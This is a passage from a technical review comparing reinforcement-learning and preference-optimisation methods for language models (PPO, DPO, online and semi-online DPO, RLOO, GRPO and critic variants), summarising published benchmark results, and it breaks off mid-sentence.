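| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The dialogue column gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems with unit tests, and their figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests. Basic PPO more than halved the model's success on introductory APPS problems but scored nearly as well on dialogue as the tuned version, so testing only on dialogue would have missed the fault. The moving reference model also changes the objective, because the KL penalty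 no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on dialogue: GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was much larger on code. In a stricter CodeContests test, where a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem and submits only ten, the SFT model solved 15.2% of problems, the PPO model solved 22.4%, and the DPO model solved none. After one pass over the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments.

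For CodeContests, DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on the model's own attempts. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, which trains on newly generated responses, but it solved only 3.2% of the problems. On APPS it did worse than SFT at every model size, even though unit tests labelled the programs almost perfectly. When none of the model's five attempts at a problem passed, the chosen program again came from the dataset. PPO also did slightly worse than SFT on APPS with a 7-billion-parameter model, and outperformed SFT only with larger models.

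A test on safety is more informative about DPO because the researchers changed its training data step by step. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset. After DPO on a separate dataset of safety comparisons, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the safety dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Generating new responses, labelling them with a reward model and repeating DPO raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, level with PPO's 99.5%. But the iterative DPO model was much less helpful than the PPO model, so better data closed only part of the gap with PPO.

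In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more evenly. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, with each method on five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | DPO, average | PPO, average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
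| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was also 1.3 points ahead on reasoning, perhaps because PPO models were far more likely to work through maths problems step by step. Its average lead on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. DPO's safety score fell much more than PPO's on that data, but the two methods were nearly equal on safety on the other four datasets.

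The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four datasets in the table. A better reward model improved PPO mainly at maths. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

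### Changing the samples but not the loss

PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once. PPO trains on responses from the current policy, gets its scores from a separate reward model, and uses a different loss. Comparing the two methods as packages can't separate these causes. Online DPO can help, because it keeps DPO's loss but samples during training:

```
repeat:
    sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy
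    score them with a reward model or a verifier
    pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one
    take a gradient step on the DPO loss
```

With a reward model, this needs no new human labels, unlike the 2019 experiments that kept labellers at work throughout training.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made this kind of comparison at Google DeepMind, using IPO's loss for both online and offline runs. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The offline runs trained directly on its labels, while the online runs used a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. On all four datasets, online training gave better responses for a given KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best policy was also better. They tried many settings for the offline runs but only one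 for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

They then tested possible explanations, one of which was that online training sees more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but in random order they were little better than the ordinary offline data on most of the datasets, so variety alone was not enough. Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses need only come from a policy close to the current one. When the pairs are fully shuffled, a policy at the start of training may have to learn from two responses that it would hardly ever write.

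Better responses did not help offline training either. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, the new policy improved only slightly on the SFT model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts.

The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies but were worse at ranking responses. The offline policies learned to pick the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs, while the online policies stayed at or below 50%. An online policy never trains on a fixed set of pairs for long, so it has little chance to learn to rank them.

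The gap also appeared on most datasets when the loss was plain SFT on the better of two responses, although there the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters. None of these experiments used PPO, and the models were small and old by 2024 standards, but the results show that changing only the source of the responses can produce a large gap.

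### Why the gap is a puzzle

The labels on fresh samples come from a reward model whose information about people's preferences comes only from the original comparisons, so sampling more responses adds no information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, however few comparisons there are.

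The theorem follows from DPO's derivation. RLHF and DPO fit the same comparisons with the same loss, so the best reward model is the implicit reward of the policy DPO finds. That policy is also the best one for that reward, so reinforcement learning arrives at the same policy. If several policies fit the comparisons equally well, both methods have the same set of solutions.

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment to match the theorem as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and gave the reward model the same starting point and comparisons as the policy. They optimised every policy with DPO, using identical settings. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. Judged by GPT-4o, this version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's,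 whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. The same procedure even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO on those comparisons, so the reward model had evidently learned something from the data that the policy had not.

The evidence did not support several explanations. Other researchers had found that adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still helped when all the original comparisons came from the SFT model, so the gain did not depend on the reward model having more varied data. However, the reward model was more accurate than the policies' implicit rewards, both on held-out comparisons and when choosing the best of many new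 summaries.

Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that judging is easier to learn than generating. In a maze, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you have to know the right turn at every junction. DPO has to learn what to write at every token directly from comparisons. A reward model can learn a simpler rule, which reinforcement learning then uses to find what to write. The theorem still holds for the exact optimum, but neural networks tend to find simple functions from limited data even when they could represent complicated ones. RLHF therefore searches, in effect, only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

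Some evidence fits this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as ones the same size as it, so judging summaries seems to be the simpler task. If the account is right, the gap should also disappear when generating is as easy as judging, and the researchers tested this in two ways. When the task was to write a two-word summary, online DPO gained at most about 1 percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, online DPO gained nothing. To score ROUGE-L perfectly, a model would have to know the human summary, in which case it could simply copy it.

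Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries give the policy less room to stray from the data, so the gap would also shrink if coverage explained it. And a reward model may be bad at predicting ROUGE-L for a post whose human summary it has never seen. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

### When the models or the data are limited

Shi and colleagues express the same idea mathematically in their account of the "dichotomy" between RLHF and DPO. DPO's policy has to encode the soft value of every partial response, which combines the reward with what the reference model would probably write next. The policy may therefore need to depend on many features even when the reward depends on only a few.

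They work this out for responses of two tokens. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token, the squared error of a separate reward model can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. They cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. If 5% of 4,096 features mattered, the reward model's squared error would be about 2.4 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a method that searches over all sets of $k$ features, which quickly becomes impractical. For a practical method, the proven bound is too loose to show an advantage in the range where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. But in a small test with GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

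The other half of Shi and colleagues' account concerns what the models can represent. RLHF does better when only the policy is too limited, and DPO does better when only the reward model is. Sampling online does not always remove DPO's disadvantage when the policy is the limited one. If the policy and the reward model are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. This is because, in their setup, online DPO gets true preference labels for its new samples, while RLHF must rely on its flawed reward model. In experiments with GPT-2, RLHF did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they froze most of the reward model.

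They also use this account to explain older results, not always convincingly. They attribute DPO's better performance than PPO on film reviews in 2023 to a weak reward model, but in that experiment DPO also beat PPO trained on the true scores instead of a reward model's. Poor tuning of PPO is at least as likely an explanation, given how much Xu and colleagues later improved PPO by tuning it.

### How fresh do the samples have to be?

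Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) answered this question in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by varying how often they updated the model that generates the training responses. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses, while in online DPO the current policy writes them at every step. Semi-online DPO falls between the two, copying the policy's weights to the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps. For comparison, they also ran GRPO, a relative of PPO that uses a group baseline.

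All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One set trained on maths problems, where a program checked the answers and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. Another trained on requests people had sent to ChatGPT, where a reward model chose the best and worst responses. The table gives accuracy on three maths tests and, for the models trained on requests, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.

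| Training | Refresh | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
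| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 |

On Math500, moving from offline to online DPO raised the score by 5 points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered it by 0.6, well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, changing the sampling raised the score by 30 points and changing the loss lowered it by 8. The ranking of the two losses is not reliable, however. It reversed on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4, both well ahead of offline DPO's 38.2.

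These results isolate the effect of sampling better than the earlier comparisons. The offline run also used the model's own responses, with labels from the same program or reward model, so the runs differed only in when the responses were generated. Swamy and colleagues would have called this offline run online, because their online method also labelled samples from the starting policy with a reward model. Replacing a fixed set of human-labelled pairs with the policy's own responses helped in their experiments, and refreshing those responses during training helped further at Meta.

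Refreshing every 100 steps was enough on maths but made training too unstable on the open-ended requests. The maths result fits Tang and colleagues' finding about slight shuffling, and it is useful because the generating model can process many prompts in parallel while the policy trains.

DPO's success on maths also contrasts with its failure on code in 2024. One possible reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which the model had no correct answer, while Xu and colleagues inserted a correct program from the dataset. Fresh sampling may also have prevented likelihood displacement. At Meta, the chosen responses did not become much less likely during training, and adding an SFT term to the loss did not help. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, or adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, worked about as well as using a single random pair.

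Online DPO runs often diverged suddenly, which the researchers reduced by increasing the small constant that Adam adds when it scales each step. If they kept the reference model fixed during maths training, responses could collapse to a very short length. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The source of the reward mattered more than the choice of loss. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on maths and open-ended requests together raised it to 57.3.

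The study tested one 8-billion-parameter model that was already instruction-tuned. It used GRPO rather than PPO. GRPO has no critic, and clipping had no effect because the study took only one step per batch. The results show that DPO's loss can match a policy gradient when both get fresh samples, but they do not show whether a critic would have helped.

### Later evidence for and against fresh samples

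In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that the samples need not be fresh. On instruction following, their online runs had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline runs. They closed the gap by regularly updating the offline methods' reference model to a recent copy of the policy and clipping each token's probability ratio before computing the loss. On maths, a similar change to GRPO let them sample new responses up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

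They explain this with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities, and argue that clipping imitates those misjudgements. The maths result suggests there is also another cause, since no human judges the answers. Their method also works only when the responses in the data are already fairly likely under the starting model. Tang and colleagues found something similar when they varied the source of the offline pairs.

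Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour online training, but few isolate its effect from other differences between the methods. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer numerical questions about cause and effect. After a short round of SFT, the model scored 51.0%. DPO raised this to 52.4%, PPO to about 92% and GRPO to 93.5%. But DPO's training responses came from a much larger model, while PPO and GRPO trained on the model's own attempts and a check of the final answer. More SFT on the larger model's good responses reached 70.2%, so those responses were useful but DPO made poor use of them.

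Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, controlled the software more tightly by running every method in the same program on Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. None of the alternatives to DPO's loss in a set of 20 was significantly better than the original. These results agree with Meta's finding that sampling matters more than the loss, but online training's 9-point lead holds for only one model size on one test. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, at 34.0% against 32.5%. On a harder maths test at 1.5 billion, five methods, including DPO's variants and GRPO, scored within 0.6 points of each other. The two other online methods scored below DPO on GSM8K at that size, at 39.6% and 5.2%. Li ran no online training at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

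Fresh samples can also do harm if the reward model is unreliable. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training in several languages, compared both versions of DPO on Danish tasks with the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's errors, whereas offline DPO used the reward model only once, to label the data. The differences are small, but the explanation fits Gao and colleagues' findings on over-optimisation.

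The line between online and offline training is also less clear in practice than in theory. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, notes that even "online" reinforcement learning is usually somewhat off-policy. Developers generate responses with separate, faster software, which does not exactly reproduce the probabilities of the model in training. Some developers also combine the two. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open family of models, developers tested offline DPO, a length-normalised version, online DPO and several ways of combining offline and online training before settling on a recipe.

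## Can reinforcement learning on language models do without the critic?

DPO removes both the critic and the sampling. Fresh samples turned out to matter a good deal, so an obvious alternative is to keep the sampling and drop only the critic. The policy still learns from scores on its own responses, but the baseline no longer requires a second trained network. It can come from the scores of other responses to the same prompt, for example. By the earlier estimate for networks with 7 billion parameters, dropping the critic cuts the memory RLHF needs from 252 gigabytes to 140.

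### Treating the whole response as one action

A critic makes updates less noisy but adds some bias, and Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models don't need this trade-off. The simulated robots in the early PPO experiments started from random policies, so noisy updates could do a lot of damage. A language model starts from pretraining and SFT, and at each step it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Its samples therefore vary much less than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

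Their second claim, mentioned in the first section, is that training can treat the whole response as a single action.

They tested the first claim by varying $\lambda$, the parameter in generalised advantage estimation that sets how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. With Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues, the reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. At $\lambda=1$ the critic still supplies a baseline, but its predictions no longer replace later rewards. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and training went slightly better without it.

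Ahmadian and colleagues then compared several methods, which differ as follows:

- The plain policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or probability ratios. It still has a critic.
- REINFORCE treats the response as one action and uses a running average of past rewards as its baseline.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

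The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred a method's response to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
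| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but I don't think the largest gap fairly measures the difference between the two algorithms.

On the Llama dialogues, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Xu and colleagues later showed how much PPO can gain from better tuning.

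The smaller steps in the table are more informative about the critic. Going from PPO to the plain policy gradient gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, and both methods have a critic. Replacing the critic with a running average gained only another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. So the critic was about as good a baseline as a single number that takes almost no compute. RLOO's further gains may come from its extra responses per prompt as well as its better baseline. It led DPO by 11.3 points on summaries (with four responses) but by only 4.7 and 2.2 points on dialogue.

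RLOO also beat RAFT, a method that samples the same number of responses but fine-tunes only on the best one. Averaged over the three settings, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons and RAFT 56.1% with two responses per prompt. With four, they won 61.9% and 59.5%. RLOO also learns from the poorer responses, which evidently helps. Ahmadian and colleagues did not use human judges or test for over-optimisation.

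### RLOO and GRPO on four answers

For $G$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, RLOO's advantage for response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times, and a program gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

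| Answer | Reward | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +0.5 | +1 |

The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 here. RLOO leaves out the response's own reward because a baseline that depends on the sampled response can bias the gradient. GRPO's mean includes that reward, which only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$, or three quarters with four answers. A slightly higher learning rate would make up for that. The important difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight each question gets.

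GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big]$$

GRPO computes and clips the probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ for each token, as PPO does. $\hat D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. PPO for language models usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

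*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train to make accurate predictions at every token when only the last token gets a score. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test that the training questions did not cover.

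The rewards in that run came from a learned reward model, although GRPO later became closely associated with verifiers. Training made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The experiments compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers, not with PPO, so they show that a group baseline works but not that a critic would have been useless.

### What a group baseline costs

The most obvious drawback of replacing the critic with a group baseline is the extra sampling. PPO can learn from a single response per prompt, but a group baseline needs at least two and often uses 8 to 64.

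Every token in a response also gets the same advantage. If the model makes an arithmetic slip, notices it and still reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the slip as strongly as the correction. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) notes that this can be a particular problem in long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version of GRPO with a reward model that scored each step, which did better than scoring only the whole answer. That suggests finer credit is useful, but providing it this way brings back a learned network.

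If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those rewards. The table gives the chance of this happening for different group sizes, assuming the answers are independent.

| Chance that an answer is correct | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
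| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The same figures apply to easy questions, with 90% and 99% instead of 10% and 1%. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed group of eight can therefore be too small for a hard question and larger than necessary for an easier one.

Small training sets can make this worse. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. Over 300 steps with eight prompts each, the model saw each of the 30 prompts about 80 times. A prompt stops contributing once all its responses score the same, so a plausible explanation is that only a few prompts were soon driving the updates. The researchers did not report how many groups had zero advantage.

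One remedy is to discard unanimous groups and sample more. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does this, but Lian found that it worked best with this feature turned off when training models on a number puzzle called Countdown. Another remedy is to vary the number of samples by prompt. *C-GRPO* (2026) needed 49% to 70% fewer training responses than a fixed group of 32, with equal or better accuracy. On GSM8K, it used an average of 10.4 responses per prompt. These savings do not count the extra responses it generates for calibration.

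### Biases from length and spread

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two biases in GRPO's formula. The first comes from dividing by the response's length, $|y_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer but only −0.001 in the long one. Dividing by length therefore reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers and increases the reward per token for short correct ones.

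Over time this can make wrong answers longer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have caused some of this growth. In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones with GRPO's averaging. Hard problems could also produce long wrong answers, so that difference alone doesn't prove that the bias had an effect.

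Dropping the critic did not cause this bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source PPO programs, some of which had it before GRPO existed. The objective in the original PPO paper has no such division. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length.

The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains, this is

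$$\mathrm{std}(R)=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight answers to a question, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 if four answers are correct and 0.33 if only one is. Dividing by it therefore increases the weight of the second case relative to the first by a factor of about 1.5. The same happens when seven of the eight answers are correct. Extra weight on a rare success may be useful, but it's less clear why a rare failure on an easy question should get it too.

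Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In the four-answer example, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5, and each token counts equally whatever the length of its response. They report that this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 27 hours of training on eight A100 processors. DAPO instead handles length by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group.

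### With two samples, GRPO resembles DPO

If rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's update has a simple form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives it for a group with $m$ correct and $n$ wrong responses, ignoring clipping and treating each response as a whole:

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\left(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\right)$$

Here $\bar s^{+}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, and $\bar s^{-}$ is the average over the wrong ones. The update makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely.

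When GRPO samples two responses to a prompt and only one is correct, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is half the difference between their gradients. If both score the same, there is no update. Each group that produces an update is therefore a preference pair, and the update points in the same direction as DPO's would for that pair. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) conclude in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is in effect online DPO.

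DPO and GRPO update the policy in similar directions, but they weight the pairs differently and have different overall objectives. DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. GRPO gives every mixed pair the same weight, and its updates fade only when the policy stops producing mixed pairs. The best policy under DPO balances reward against KL divergence, while the best policy under GRPO without a KL penalty maximises the share of correct answers.

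With two samples per question, the group mean can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, but the errors in this baseline average out over many pairs. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. A correct response gets an advantage of +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $1-p$. Similarly, a wrong response averages $-p$. These averages equal the advantages that a perfect critic would give at the start of the response. Large groups give the same values divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and Wu and colleagues describe it as an open question whether this scaling helps.

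They compared groups of 2 and 16 on several models. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem for two of these models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Model and training set | Group size | Hours | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 2 | 2.4 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, MATH | 16 | 9.3 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 13.2 |
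| Qwen, DAPO-Math-Sub | 2 | 3.6 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, DAPO-Math-Sub | 16 | 17.7 | 77.4 | 69.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2 | 7.1 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16 | 38.4 | 76.0 | 58.9 | 27.0 |

Overall, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. That makes it hard to argue that GRPO works because large groups give accurate baselines. The result also fits Meta's finding that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on maths.

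Small groups are most likely to fall short on hard questions. Wu and colleagues reply that, for the same total number of responses, many groups of two are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as a few groups of 16, because the policy improves between groups. But in their main experiments, training with groups of two used only an eighth as many responses as training with groups of 16. The DeepSeek model's chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% after training with groups of two, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16. Having fewer attempts at hard questions during training may explain that gap.

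Other studies also find benefits from larger groups. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the gradients within a group lie mostly along about two directions, whether the group has two, four or eight responses. Models still learned faster on GSM8K with larger groups because these gave better estimates of those directions. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tried groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that the best group size increased with the computing budget. The best size probably depends on the task too. On classical reinforcement learning tasks, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of eight generally did better than groups of 16 to 128.

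### What an accurate critic could add

A group baseline can show that a response was better than the others in its group, but not which part made it better. A critic could identify that part if its predictions for partial responses were accurate. However, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that PPO's critics on maths problems were barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps.

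Instead of training a critic, VinePPO estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling several continuations and counting how many reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed before a step and only two of eight succeed after it, the step's advantage is about −0.5, even if the original response reached the right answer. This works because software can restart a language model from any point in a text, which is rarely possible for a physical robot. VinePPO outperformed PPO on MATH and GSM8K, matching its best results with up to nine times fewer gradient updates and up to three times less training time. This is evidence for judging individual steps, but against using a trained critic to do so.

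Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tried to repair the critic instead, with a method called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They trace PPO's failures on long reasoning to two causes. First, a critic copied from a reward model starts with poor predictions for unfinished responses, so they train it on the starting policy's responses before PPO begins. Second, with $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward has almost no direct influence on the early tokens of a long response. They therefore train the critic with $\lambda=1$, so that the final reward directly influences every prediction, and keep a lower $\lambda$ for the policy.

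VAPO, a follow-up by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), also raises the policy's $\lambda$ as responses get longer. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with VAPO scored about 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic, and 5 for ordinary PPO. Without the critic's initial training, VAPO scored only 11, so a bad critic can be much worse than none. A carefully trained one may be better, but the critic doesn't account for all of the 10-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also added a supervised loss on correct answers, and without that loss its score fell to 54.

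*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler recipe: ordinary PPO with a critic, $\lambda=1$, rewards for correct answers and no KL penalty. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek used for a smaller version of R1-Zero, it got better results on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a science test in a tenth of the training steps. This shows that PPO can handle long reasoning without elaborate modifications, at least when $\lambda$ is 1. The critic may not have caused the improvement, though, because the two projects differed in their data and software as well as their algorithms.

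On shorter tasks, keeping or dropping the critic often makes little difference. PPO and GRPO did about equally well in Chen, Chen and Lu's study of causal questions. Lian trained the same model with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on Countdown, and all three improved its general reasoning.

A critic seems most likely to justify the memory it uses when responses are long, some steps matter much more than others, and developers can train it well before relying on it. It is hard to justify when responses are short and take little compute to sample, because a few extra answers provide a good enough baseline.

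In principle, a critic would help most with agents that spend hours running programs and reading the results. Sampling 16 attempts at each task takes a lot of compute, and comparing the final scores of two attempts reveals little about any action taken after they diverged. A critic could judge each step of a single attempt. But success is also harder to predict from halfway through a long task, and restarting from that point, the approach VinePPO uses, would require restoring the files and programs the agent has changed as well as the text.

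## What did outcome-based reinforcement learning keep from these methods?

Once the critic is gone, the reward model is the only network left in RLHF whose job is to judge responses. When a verifier can check the answer, developers can replace that network too. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept RLHF's objective and changed only the source of the reward:

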